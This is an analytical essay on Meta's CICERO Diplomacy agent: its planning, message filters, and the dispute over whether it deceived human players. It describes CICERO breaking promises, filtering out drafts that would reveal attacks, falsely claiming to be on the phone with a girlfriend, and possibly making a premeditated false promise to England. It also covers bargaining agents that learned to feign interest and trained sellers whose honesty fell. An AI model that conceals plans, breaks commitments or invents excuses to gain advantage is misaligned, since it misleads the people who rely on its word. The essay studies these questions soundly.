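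Suppose CICERO, playing France, predicts that England's army will hold in Belgium with 65% probability, support France's move into Burgundy with 30%, and move to Holland with 5%. CICERO's expected scores for these options are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.19, and people might well talk about all three. The move to Holland would help France most, but CICERO drops it because 5% is less than one-tenth of 65%. Support is the better remaining option for France, so the intent has England supporting the attack, even though CICERO thinks England is more likely to hold. The language model then writes a message asking for support.

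At this step, CICERO's messages become an attempt to influence another player. The planner picks a move for England that is better for CICERO than the one it predicts England will make, and that England might still accept. The message then argues for that move. The language model chooses the wording, and the planner does not compare different arguments for the same request.

An intent also covers the next few turns, up to the next one in which units move. CICERO fills in these later orders with a model that imitates people instead of planning them, partly to save time and partly because the later position is so uncertain. So if CICERO writes about what it will do next spring, the statement is based on a guess about what a person in its place would intend.

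A separate model decides whether to write to a player. It was trained on the timing of human messages and does not receive the intent as input. On its own, it would have written too little, since the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. The team therefore added rules. In the first two years of a game, CICERO tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. Later, it tries to write to another player whenever its plan involves the two of them supporting each other or attacking the same opponent.

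CICERO's style was erratic in the first message of a game, when the model had no earlier conversation to continue. The team had Diplomacy experts write friendly openings, then put two of them, addressed to other players, into the model's input as though CICERO had already sent them. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the version with these examples 73% of the time. Some of the friendliness in CICERO's opening messages therefore came from the experts, but the intent still determined what each message proposed.

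### How well the text follows the plan

A language model can ignore part of its input, so the team checked whether intents controlled the model's messages. In one example, CICERO plays England, and the model is given different intents for the same position and conversation. If the intent is to convoy an army to Belgium with French help, the model asks France to support the move. If the intent is to send the army to Norway and help France take Belgium, it offers France support instead.

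For a broader test, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the model in 126 situations from human games. One version received only the conversation, another also received the position and earlier orders, and the full version received the intent as well. Experts then rated the unfiltered messages.

| Messages rated as | Conversation only | With the position | With the position and intent |
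| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent with the position | 61.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Consistent with the plan | 76.2% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| High quality compared with an average player's | 20.6% | 29.4% | 37.3% |

With intents, 117 of the 126 messages fitted the plan, compared with 96 for the plain language model. The intent accounts for 12 of the additional 21 consistent messages, and information about the position for the other 9. The plain model had no access to the plan, so presumably many of its messages were too vague to contradict anything, or the plan was obvious.

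The raters were two expert players who had also co-written the paper. They didn't know which version had written each message, but they had chosen the situations because they found them interesting. The results therefore compare the three versions fairly, but they are less reliable evidence of how CICERO wrote in ordinary positions. Even with intents, about one message in 14 contradicted the plan, and well under half were notably good. CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game, so without further checks it would have contradicted its own plan several times a game.

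### How the plan changes during a turn

CICERO recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, according to the main paper. If England refuses the request for support, the anchor for England changes, the prediction changes, and CICERO may drop the attack on Burgundy. Its next message to England or Germany will come from the new plan. Two messages from the same turn can therefore contradict each other even though each one matched the plan when CICERO wrote it.

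The supplement qualifies this for the games against people, which allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. In those games, CICERO saved its intents and reused them for several messages if nothing new had come in. It also ran on several machines at once, one for the conversation with each player and one to keep its orders up to date. A new message from Germany did not interrupt a message that CICERO was already writing to England, so the message to England could be slightly out of date and rest on a plan that Germany's message had already overturned.

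CICERO records its intents, so researchers can check what it was planning when it wrote a given message. Wongkamjan and colleagues used these records in their study of the agent. They had no such record for the human players, so they had to ask them to enter their planned moves before negotiation began.

### The final orders and the price of inconsistency

When the negotiation time runs out, CICERO plays its most recent plan. It chooses that plan with a rule that resembles piKL but yields a single action instead of a set of probabilities. The rule picks the action *a* that maximizes

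*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003.

Here *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected score if it plays *a* against the other players' predicted orders, and τ(*a*) is the probability the imitation model assigns to *a* given CICERO's conversations. The second term favors orders that fit what CICERO and the other players have said.

One can work out how strong this preference is. CICERO will choose action *b* over action *a* only if

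*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) > λ log(τ(*a*) / τ(*b*)).

Suppose CICERO, playing France, has told England that the French fleet will leave the English Channel, and the imitation model now assigns leaving ten times the probability of staying. The right-hand side is 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007. CICERO will keep the fleet in the Channel if the expected gain from staying is greater than that.

The value function predicts final scores, which average about 0.143, so a required gain of 0.007 is about 5% of an average score. The required gain rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of how many times likelier the alternative move is. If leaving the Channel were a thousand times as likely as staying, CICERO would still stay for a gain of 0.021.

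| How much likelier the expected action is | Gain needed to abandon it | Share of an average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.002 | 1.5% |
| 10 times | 0.007 | 5% |
| 100 times | 0.014 | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.021 | 15% |

CICERO expects other players to stick to what they have said more closely than it does itself. If it models England with λ = 0.1, and England's promised order starts out ten times as likely as some alternative, the alternative must be worth 0.23 more to England before CICERO considers the two equally likely. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a smaller λ for CICERO's own orders so that it could depart from the typical human move when that move was poor, but this also lets it depart from what it has said.

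The first turn is probably an exception. The team multiplied its λ values by ten for that turn so that CICERO would play the same variety of openings as people do. If the increase applied to the final choice of move, as that purpose implies, CICERO would have switched from one opening move to another that was a tenth as likely only for a gain of about 0.07, half of an average score.

The penalty applies to actions that the imitation model gives a low probability, whether or not they break a promise. The model learned from games in which people sometimes betrayed each other. If people in France's position typically promise to leave the Channel and then stay, the model may give staying a high probability despite the promise, and CICERO would incur little or no penalty for breaking its word. The penalty would be larger in a position where people nearly always keep such promises.

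The Conditional Deviator in Kramár and colleagues' experiments broke a contract for any gain, so CICERO's rule is somewhat stricter. But neither agent accounts for everything it loses through a betrayal. CICERO's value function doesn't receive the messages, so its estimate doesn't reflect whether England is furious or has merely been unlucky. The team acknowledges that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how it affects a relationship over the rest of the game. If France keeps its fleet in the Channel and England refuses to cooperate for the next three years, the estimate that justified the move will have left out most of that loss.

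## The limits on what CICERO could say

CICERO wrote in ordinary English, but a language channel can still be limited in any of three respects. *Range* is the set of sentences a system can send. *Control* is which features of a message its planner sets. *Search* is how hard the system looks for the sentence that will have the best effect on the reader.

CICERO was closer to a language model that merely imitates Diplomacy players than to Kramár and colleagues' contract agents. The contract agents could send only formal proposals, but their planner controlled everything in a proposal and looked for the best one. A model that merely imitates players can write almost anything, but no part of it compares sentences by their effect. CICERO could also write a wide range of messages. Its planner controlled little besides the moves under discussion, and CICERO searched only lightly for effective wording.

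### What the filters removed

CICERO's sampling method ruled out some sentences before any filter ran. The language model chose each token from only the most likely ones, which together made up 90% of the probability, so it rarely produced very odd wording.

Brown and colleagues report many mistakes in the remaining drafts, including contradictions, descriptions of moves that had never happened and wrong unit counts. Their main defense was 16 classifiers, each trained to tell real human messages from damaged or machine-written ones. To make the damaged messages, the team swapped place names, so that "Move to Paris this turn" might become "Move to Picardy this turn". They also blanked out half the words of a message and had a weak model fill the gaps without seeing the game. Some classifiers specialized in numbers, negations or reasons. CICERO discarded a draft if any classifier scored it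 above that classifier's threshold for nonsense.

Experts labeled 1,448 messages from development games and marked 348 of them as nonsense. At the final settings, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all the messages, so they must also have rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. About 6% of the messages that passed were nonsense, compared with 24% of the full set. The team had tuned the thresholds on these same messages, so the results probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy. On a separate set of 362, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. In tournament play they rejected 53% of drafts, so CICERO had to write about two messages for every one that passed.

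A filter like this could favor empty messages such as "ok", because they contain little that could be wrong. The team found that median message length fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages with at least 30 characters. Length is a crude measure of content, but the small drop among longer messages suggests that detailed proposals usually passed the filter.

Another filter compared each draft with CICERO's plan. Suppose CICERO, playing France, plans to attack Burgundy. A model estimates the probability of that attack from the conversation so far, then estimates it again with the draft added. If the probability falls by more than 0.005, CICERO discards the draft. The team set this threshold using 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%) and rejected 24% of the others. In live games it rejected about 19% of drafts. It tested only CICERO's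 own orders for the current turn, so a false claim about Italy's plans could pass.

CICERO also had some simpler rules. The table gives the share of drafts that each rule rejected in a sample of 1,330 from its first 15 official games.

| What the rule rejected | Share of drafts |
| --- | --- |
| Messages under 20 characters, if they opened a turn's conversation or followed another short one | 10.0% |
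| Exact repeats within a turn | 3.8% |
| Web addresses, e-mail addresses, common names, faulty formatting | 1.1% |
| Personal life, other games, website problems | 0.8% |
| Offensive or rude language | 0.3% |

The team could not use standard classifiers to detect offensive language, because "Let's attack France" is a normal message in Diplomacy. They started from an existing list of offensive words, then added hostile phrases from human games and insults the model produced when prompted with openings such as "He's such a..."

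The rule about off-board subjects was a list of roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". Online players often discuss these subjects, so the model had learned to do the same, with no facts to draw on. The team wanted to stop it from inventing things rather than confine it to the game. A list of phrases can't block a whole subject, and CICERO once told a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

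The blocks on web addresses, e-mail addresses and names were meant to protect the privacy of the people whose messages the model was trained on. As a side effect, they made it harder for CICERO to move a conversation off the site.

All of these filters work by rejecting messages. None requires a message to be about the game, and a promise, threat, compliment or rumor could get through if it resembled what people write. The filters also missed some obvious errors. In an example from Meta AI, CICERO suggests that Italy move to Venice and later objects to the same move.

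### What the planner did not control

CICERO's intents listed only legal orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited its control over when to reveal information, ask questions or explain its actions. The planner also had no control over tone or long-term relationships.

CICERO's messages still contained questions, reasons and friendly remarks, because human messages do. In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO played France and tried to get Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. CICERO suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, CICERO listed two moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from the Ionian to the Tyrrhenian Sea, and Turkey replied, "hm, you're right". CICERO also wrote that Turkey would take Rome in the fall and Austria would collapse.

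The planner could have supplied the two moves, and the model that fills in later turns could have supplied the plan for the fall. But it was the language model that answered the objection with a route to Rome rather than an apology or a threat. The exchange persuaded Turkey, but CICERO had not planned it as an argument.

Even CICERO's decision to write to a player seldom depended on its plan. One rule was that it should write to players it planned to cooperate with. After the first two years of a game, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages CICERO sent.

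### How CICERO compared possible messages

CICERO had one component, the *value filter*, that judged wording by its likely effect. The team added it because messages based on CICERO's real plans could reveal those plans. The filter judged eight drafts written for the same intent.

For each draft *m*, the imitation model rereads the conversation as though CICERO had already sent *m*. This gives a new anchor policy, from which piKL predicts the recipient's orders. CICERO then calculates how well its planned orders would do against them:

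*V*(*m*) = Σ_b π(*b* | *m*) × *u*(*a*, *b*).

Here *a* is CICERO's planned orders, *b* is a set of orders the recipient might give, π(*b* | *m*) is the predicted probability of *b* after the recipient reads *m*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is CICERO's expected score. A message can raise *V* only by changing what the recipient is likely to do. Because piKL also weighs the recipient's interests, proposing a move that is obviously bad for the recipient does little to raise *V*.

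If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO drops the bottom three and picks one of the other five at random. Otherwise it drops none. The team chose these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

In the Burgundy position, suppose France is about to attack with English support. Germany can save its army in Burgundy by supporting it from Munich. France's expected score is 0.13 if Germany does this and 0.18 if it doesn't. CICERO, playing France, has eight drafts to Germany (the numbers are invented):

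| Drafts | Number | Chance that Germany defends | France's expected score | Chance of sending one, before and after the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal the attack | 3 | 90% | 0.135 | 37.5%, 0% |
| Discuss Russia | 4 | 40% | 0.160 | 50%, 80% |
| Promise to leave Burgundy alone | 1 | 20% | 0.170 | 12.5%, 20% |

The scores differ by 0.035, so the filter applies and removes the three drafts that reveal the attack.

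The team could have had CICERO always send the highest-scoring draft, but they chose the milder rule to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. When experts compared pairs of messages in 127 situations, 62% of their preferences were for the message that the filter kept. Chance would give 50%, so the filter helped somewhat, at least in the experts' judgment. The test did not measure how the messages affected other players' moves.

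### How strong the selection was

The strength of a filter can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the selection involved in choosing one of two equally likely options. Keeping five drafts out of eight raises each survivor's chance from 1/8 to 1/5, a factor of 1.6. That is

log₂(8/5) ≈ 0.68 bits

when the filter applies. Since it applies about 15% of the time, the average is 0.15 × 0.68, or about 0.1 bits per message. Sending the best of eight drafts every time would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, about 30 times as much.

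These figures describe the choice among a given set of eight drafts. The effect on CICERO's messages overall is smaller, because the drafts vary and a set of eight may contain nothing unusual. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that choosing the best of *n* outputs moves a model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. For eight drafts, this limit is 1.74 bits. By the same measure, CICERO's rule moves the distribution by roughly 0.36 bits when it applies, if no two drafts have equal scores. The average of 0.1 bits is therefore somewhat too high.

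The other filters selected more strongly. The nonsense classifiers let through 47% of drafts, which amounts to about 1.1 bits of selection per message, and the check against the plan added about 0.3 bits. Measured in bits, CICERO therefore selected its wording roughly ten times as strongly for resembling a sensible human message as for its expected effect on the reader.

The 0.1-bit figure excludes the planner's earlier choice of which orders to suggest to the recipient. If four sets of orders counted as plausible, this choice amounted to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 20 times the value filter's average. CICERO therefore optimized what to ask for much more than how to ask for it. The figure also excludes whatever skill the language model learned from human players, who chose their words to win.

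Nor do bits measure consequences, since a one-bit choice between "yes" and "no" may decide a turn.

Random choice among the better options resembles a proposal from AI safety research. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, an agent that scores a range of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Its expected harm, including harm the scoring misses, is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of picking at random from the whole range.

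For CICERO's rule, 1/*q* is 8/5, or 1.6. If one unfiltered message in 100 would cause harm that the value function doesn't measure, filtering could raise that to at most 1.6 in 100, while always sending the highest-rated of eight messages could raise it to 8. This limit applies only to a single choice. Taylor found that quantilizers can do badly in repeated games, and if some harm required a series of selected messages, the factors of 1.6 could multiply. The limit is also relative to the starting distribution, which for CICERO was the writing of people who sometimes lied.

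### Selecting for concealment

In the Burgundy example, all three messages that the filter removed were true. Brown and colleagues compare the situation to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player shouldn't honestly announce "rock". The filter does not test whether a message is true, and the false promise to leave Burgundy alone has the highest score. But CICERO picks at random from the five surviving messages, so the high score makes the false promise no more likely to be sent than a remark about Russia. Removing the other three messages raises the chance of sending each survivor by the same factor of 1.6.

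A promise to leave Burgundy alone will probably fail the check against CICERO's plan, because it makes the planned attack look less likely. An announcement of the attack passes this check but fails the value filter. Drafts that change the subject are the most likely to pass both.

CICERO's filters thus tended to favor concealment but not falsehood, though individual lies could still get through. The plan check missed about a third of the contradictions in its test and didn't cover claims about other players. The value filter also removed messages for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as requesting the wrong move.

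Concealment can still mislead. If Germany receives a friendly message about Russia and nothing about Burgundy, it may conclude that Burgundy is safe. An experienced player would be less likely to assume this, since rivals seldom announce their attacks. Comparing CICERO's statements with its orders would reveal no broken promise in this conversation, even though CICERO had filtered out every draft that would have warned Germany.

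### Training the wording to win

CICERO's language model was never trained on the results of its games, because its self-play involved no messages. Other researchers have used the outcomes of negotiations to train a model's wording.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), five years before CICERO, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook optimized a negotiating agent's messages for its score. Their agents divided books, hats and balls with a partner, and each side knew only its own values for the items. The team trained a model on 5,808 human dialogues, then trained it further to raise its score. Their strongest agent also generated ten possible replies at each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the reply with the highest expected score. Choosing one reply in ten is 3.3 bits of selection per message, not counting the training.

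With human partners, the imitation model averaged 4.7 points out of 10 and its partners 5.8. The strongest agent averaged 4.6 and its partners 4.2. It bargained harder, and people walked away more often, so 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitation model.

These agents also learned, without being explicitly programmed to, to feign interest in an item worthless to them and then give it up as a supposed concession. Lewis and colleagues explain that people in the training data were mostly honest, so a model that imitates them gives a deceptive message a low probability, but a search for high scores can still select it. CICERO's value filter could also give a false message a high score, but it never selected the highest-scoring draft.

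Training against simulated partners has another weakness. The 2017 agents often began a message with "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to predict that such an opening would end the negotiation, as it often did in the human data.

CICERO's designers saw a similar problem in simulated games. Making CICERO send about four times as many messages raised its average score against six imitation agents from 32.0% to 50.4%. Removing the intents or the nonsense filters did not lower its score. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate. If the team had trained CICERO's wording to win these games, CICERO would presumably have learned to flood the other agents with messages.

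More recent systems show that reward can change features of language that CICERO's planner did not affect. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small language models trained on bargaining games used more firm phrases such as "final offer". The share of messages with such phrases rose from 3% to 23% when the models haggled over Craigslist goods and from 2% to 43% in a job interview game. In a third game, the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that moved from naive bargaining to verbal persuasion during training. It earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4.

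*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) goes further by basing part of its agents' reward on how they change what other players believe or decide. The agents play games in which some players have hidden roles.

Optimizing for a result doesn't always make a model's messages more forceful, though. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a model to buy or sell goods with its own profit as the only reward. A second language model rated its honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading statements that are technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Honesty fell by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, though nothing in the reward favored dishonesty. Yet the messages remained bland and pleasant, and it was mostly the prices that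 changed. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money.

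## Did CICERO plan to deceive?

Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest. A year later, Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the transcripts of its games for *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, and called it an expert liar. The transcripts show what CICERO wrote, but they don't establish what honesty requires or what CICERO was planning when it wrote a particular message.

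### What counts as honest

The Meta team judged the honesty of each message separately. It counted a message as honest if it matched the orders CICERO planned to give when sending it, even if the plan later changed.

A *lie* is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. It is doubtful whether CICERO could lie in this sense, because it is unclear whether such a program believes anything. One can still check whether a message contradicted the intent behind it, meaning the planned orders that the language model received as input.

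Park, Goldstein and colleagues define *deception* as systematically producing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They look for a regular pattern of behavior that tends to mislead people, and ask whether it would count as deceptive in a human. They keep this definition in *AI deception* (2024), the version published in the journal *Patterns*.

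Other writers define deception differently. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* contrasts two older definitions. Bond and Robinson's covers any false communication that benefits the communicator, while Whaley's requires an intent to manipulate. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research on animal signals and defines deception as inducing false beliefs that benefit the system itself. An animal can do that without understanding what it is doing. A program can more easily meet definitions like this, but meeting them doesn't show that it planned to deceive.

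The standards can classify the same message differently in ordinary play. Suppose CICERO, playing France, tells England that it will move its fleet out of the English Channel, and plans to do so. Two minutes later Germany makes a better offer, CICERO changes its plan, and the fleet stays. The message is honest by Meta's standard, and it is not a lie, but it is a *broken commitment*, meaning a stated order that does not appear among the speaker's final orders, whatever the reason.

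Park and colleagues set a stricter standard in *AI Deception*. They say that a commitment must be honest when it is made and that the speaker must then keep it. France fails the second requirement. It is less clear whether France also deceived England under their definition, because the definition requires a pattern and France dropped only one promise.

The standards also give different results for the kind of concealment that CICERO's filters favored. If France is about to attack Germany and sends it only true statements about Russia, the message passes Meta's test. Under Park and colleagues' definition, it counts as deception if France regularly gains from making Germany feel safe in this way.

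Silence is harder to judge. In the Channel example, England still believes that the fleet will leave, and France has three minutes left to correct the mistake. Meta's standard applies to messages, so it doesn't cover France's failure to send one. Most people would say that France should tell England. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport and then makes other plans has not lied, but is still expected to call the friend.

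CICERO was poorly equipped to warn England of a change in plan. The model that controlled when CICERO sent messages did not receive its plan as input, so a decision to turn against England could not trigger a message to England. If the language model had drafted a warning anyway, the value filter might well have blocked it.

The most serious charge against CICERO is *premeditated deception*, meaning that it already planned to betray a player when it reassured them, so a sincere change of plan can't excuse the reassurance.

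### Meta's case

A person who lies in Diplomacy has to keep track of two sets of orders, the real ones and the ones they claim they will give. CICERO's planner produced only one set for CICERO itself, so it had no false plan to pass to the language model. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to keep CICERO's messages consistent with its actions.

The planner also could not devise a long deception, because it considered only what a message would do in the current turn. A human player might spend two years winning England's trust to exploit it in the third, but CICERO could not estimate the value of that trust.

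Mike Lewis, a member of the team who had also worked on the 2017 bargaining agents that learned to feign interest in worthless items, made the same case on Twitter. He wrote that CICERO was designed never to "intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched the actions it planned when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed those plans later.

On December 8, 2022, the team answered questions on Reddit through an account called MetaAI_Official. In one answer, it said that CICERO did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because it might change its mind, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that CICERO had only ever "lied" by accident. He wrote that one could see that CICERO meant its messages when it sent them and genuinely changed its plan later.

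Goff's answer carries some weight because he had watched CICERO's plans as well as its messages. But he named no particular game, and CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. He could easily have missed a few exceptions even if his general impression of its behavior was correct.

The supplement also describes a Diplomacy expert's review of five games that CICERO played against itself. The expert looked at draft messages that the system had blocked because they seemed to contradict its plan. Most did not clearly contradict it, and the expert found no case in which a blocked inconsistency would have helped CICERO. If the language model had been good at inventing useful lies, some should have appeared among these drafts. However, five games is a small sample, and the review covered blocked drafts rather than messages that CICERO sent to people.

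According to the same Reddit answer, the best players seldom lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built. That may be a good reason to build an honest agent, but CICERO itself could not act on it.

Some descriptions of CICERO claimed much more than its design supports. Its language model learned from people who sometimes lied, and according to the paper, CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Yet Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reported that its creators had intentionally removed the ability to lie. Meta AI also promoted honesty as one of CICERO's strengths as a player. Its *AI at Meta presents Cicero* includes reassuring an ally about CICERO's intentions among the things CICERO might do in conversation. The ally would probably take such a reassurance to cover more than the next few seconds.

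### Three disputed conversations

Peter Park told Courthouse News that the paper's sentence about honesty struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", because well-timed betrayal is an important part of Diplomacy. So he and his colleagues went through the game data that Meta had released. They report many examples of deception and describe several, but they give no count, so their survey can't show how common such messages were.

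In one game CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. A change of plan could explain the broken commitment, but CICERO's answer doesn't help to establish whether there was one. Like all of CICERO's reasons, it came from the language model, which was imitating what people write after a betrayal. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but the message doesn't record that prediction.

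In another game CICERO, playing France, agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon after making this promise, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues class this as a betrayal but don't call it premeditated.

This case shows a weakness in Meta's standard, which a promise can meet even when CICERO has planned for only a small part of it. A demilitarized zone is normally meant to last, but CICERO's intents reached no further than the next movement turn. If CICERO, playing France, planned to stay out of the zone that spring, its agreement matched its intent, even though it had no plan for the following year.

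In its best-known message, which was unrelated to orders, CICERO told another player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO's infrastructure had failed for ten minutes during the game, and the player asked where it had been when it came back. Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust in CICERO by making it seem like a person with a girlfriend.

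The statement was false, and no change of plan could have made it true. But CICERO had no information about the outage, so it could not have been hiding it. Its language model had learned that people who disappear from a game give reasons like this, and the list of blocked phrases did not catch this one. The message may have been useful, but nothing in CICERO's design suggests that it chose the message for that reason.

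The player's false belief that they were talking to a person came partly from Bakhtin and colleagues, who deliberately did not tell the players in these games that one of them was an AI. This was the clearest intentional concealment in the experiment, although the website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and the team informed everyone who had played after the experiment ended.

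### The promise to England

Park and colleagues base their charge of premeditation on a single exchange, which they identify as part of Game 438141. CICERO played France in that game and won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The exchange concerned the North Sea, which is vital to England because it touches England's east coast and gives access to Norway, Denmark, Holland and Belgium.

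CICERO, playing France, discussed with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they settled on an attack. It then promised to help England against any power that moved in there. When England accepted, CICERO told Germany that they could go ahead and that England thought France was supporting him.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO made its alliance with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

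1. CICERO planned an attack on the North Sea with Germany.
2. CICERO later promised England that it would defend the North Sea.
3. CICERO still planned the attack when it made that promise.
4. A player who promises to defend a place while planning to help attack it is engaged in premeditated deception.

The promise is in the transcript, and the last premise is close to a definition. The original plan is inferred from what CICERO wrote to Germany, but Meta can't easily reject that inference, because its team maintains that CICERO's messages matched its plans. If they did, a message arranging an attack is good evidence of a plan to attack.

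The weak point is the claim that the plan was still in place when CICERO wrote to England. CICERO recomputed its plan as messages were sent and received, so the transcript, which shows that it talked with Germany first, doesn't establish that the resulting plan survived until then. The claim would be safer for a human player, who is unlikely to forget a newly arranged attack while writing to the victim.

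CICERO's plan could change twice during a negotiation. Suppose CICERO is playing France and expects a score of 0.170 if it helps Germany attack and 0.166 if it helps England defend (the numbers are invented). It also gives a small bonus to orders that fit its conversations. At first the two options fit equally well, so it plans to attack. England then asks for protection, and people in France's position who have had that conversation are five times as likely to defend as to attack. This adds 0.003 × log 5, or about 0.005, to the score for defending relative to attacking. That is more than the difference of 0.004, so CICERO plans to defend and tells England so. Germany then writes again, the two options fit equally well once more, and CICERO goes back to planning the attack.

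Every message in this sequence would be honest by Meta's standard. But the sequence depends on the two options being nearly equal in value. If attacking were better by 0.02, the conversation with England would have to make defending nearly 800 times as likely as attacking before the bonus changed the plan. The new messages could cause a larger reversal if they also changed CICERO's predictions. For example, if CICERO stopped expecting Germany to attack, there would be no attack to support.

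CICERO could plausibly also have had conflicting plans at the same time. Separate machines handled its conversations, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe them as operating wholly independently. Because planning involved random sampling, two machines might choose different orders even from the same information. The machine talking to Germany could have been planning an attack while the machine talking to England was planning a defense, which would make it hard to say what "CICERO's plan" was at that moment.

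When CICERO told Germany that England thought France was supporting him, its language model could see the promise to England, because it read CICERO's conversations with all six other players. But the remark would be as natural after a sincere promise and a change of plan as after a deliberate lie, so it can't establish why CICERO made the promise.

The remark rules out the most innocent description of the episode, because in it CICERO wrote that England had a false belief and used that message to arrange an attack on England. Even if each earlier message had been sincere, CICERO was now encouraging an ally to exploit a mistake that CICERO had caused. If CICERO had changed its mind, it did not plan from the start to mislead England, but England was still misled.

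### Three explanations

The promise has three main possible explanations: CICERO made a *false promise* that served its existing plan, it had a *changed plan* when it wrote to England, or it sent a *stray message* that contradicted its plan and got past the filters.

CICERO would not have needed a component that decides to lie in order to make a false promise. When it wrote to a player, its planner also chose orders for that player, picking the plausible ones that were best for CICERO. If CICERO, playing France, was planning to help attack the North Sea, the best orders for England would presumably leave the North Sea exposed. The language model would then have to write a message that fitted both the English fleet's departure and the French attack. A promise to protect the North Sea fits the departure very well but contradicts the attack.

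This is the closest CICERO's design comes to planning a deception. The planner would have selected a mistake for England to make, and the language model would have generated a message to match.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a study of how deception can emerge from reasoning about other minds, puts CICERO among systems that learn to hide information without an explicit model of their opponent. That seems wrong, or at least too simple, because CICERO explicitly predicted what each player would do and how a draft message would change that. But it lacked a model of the opponent's beliefs. It could estimate that a promise would make England less likely to guard the North Sea, but it had no separate representation of England's belief that France would help.

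The Meta team attributes CICERO's broken promises in general to changes of plan. For that to explain this case, the plan must have changed twice, each time toward what the listener wanted to hear. That would be a suspicious coincidence with a human, but it is less suspicious with CICERO because its planner gave weight to whatever its conversations suggested.

Stray messages were probably not rare. In the sample the team used to set the filter against them, about 0.9% of the messages that passed (7 of roughly 760) still contradicted the plan. At that rate, CICERO would have sent nearly 50 contradictory messages in its 40 league games. The estimate is rough because the sample came from an early version of the agent, but it suggests that anyone who searched the transcripts for messages that contradicted CICERO's plans should have been able to find some.

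The language model may also have gone wrong in a conversation like this one because of how its training data was labeled. The team had relabeled the human messages so that a lie would usually appear alongside the friendly orders it described. This works well if only the final orders expose the lie. But the intent model, which produced the labels, read the sender's messages to every other player. If a person playing France had just arranged an attack with Germany and then told England not to worry, the intent model would have had both conversations as input and might have labeled the message to England with the attack.

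CICERO's language model would then have learned to write reassuring messages when given hostile plans, in the very situations where people double-cross one another. How often this happened is unknown. The invented messages in which England and France confirm their orders would have shifted the label back toward the friendly plan.

The filter that compared draft messages with CICERO's plan could have failed here for a similar reason. If CICERO had already arranged an attack with Germany in plain words, one friendly line to England might have done little to make the attack look less likely.

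The three explanations predict different records for the moment when CICERO wrote to England:

| Explanation | France's planned orders | England's orders in the intent | What else to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False promise | Help attack the North Sea | Orders that leave the North Sea exposed | The value filter scored the promise above drafts that promised nothing |
| Changed plan | Help defend the North Sea | Orders that work with French support | France's plan had changed since the first talk with Germany, and changed back later |
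| Stray message | Help attack the North Sea | Orders that a promise of protection would not encourage | The promise scored no better than other drafts |

France's planned orders alone would show whether the plan had changed, but not whether the message was a false promise or a stray one, because France was planning to attack in both cases. Telling those apart would require England's half of the intent and the scores of the other drafts. Even a high score would leave some doubt, because the value filter only removed the worst drafts and chose at random among the rest.

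Researchers could also restore the position and conversations from just before the promise, run CICERO's planner several hundred times, and count how often it chose to attack. Meta released the code and, according to Meta AI, offered access to the trained model on request. A change of plan would be unlikely if the planner chose to attack 95% of the time, but an even split would make a change of plan, or two machines with different plans, quite plausible. The original log would be better evidence, because a rerun gives only probabilities.

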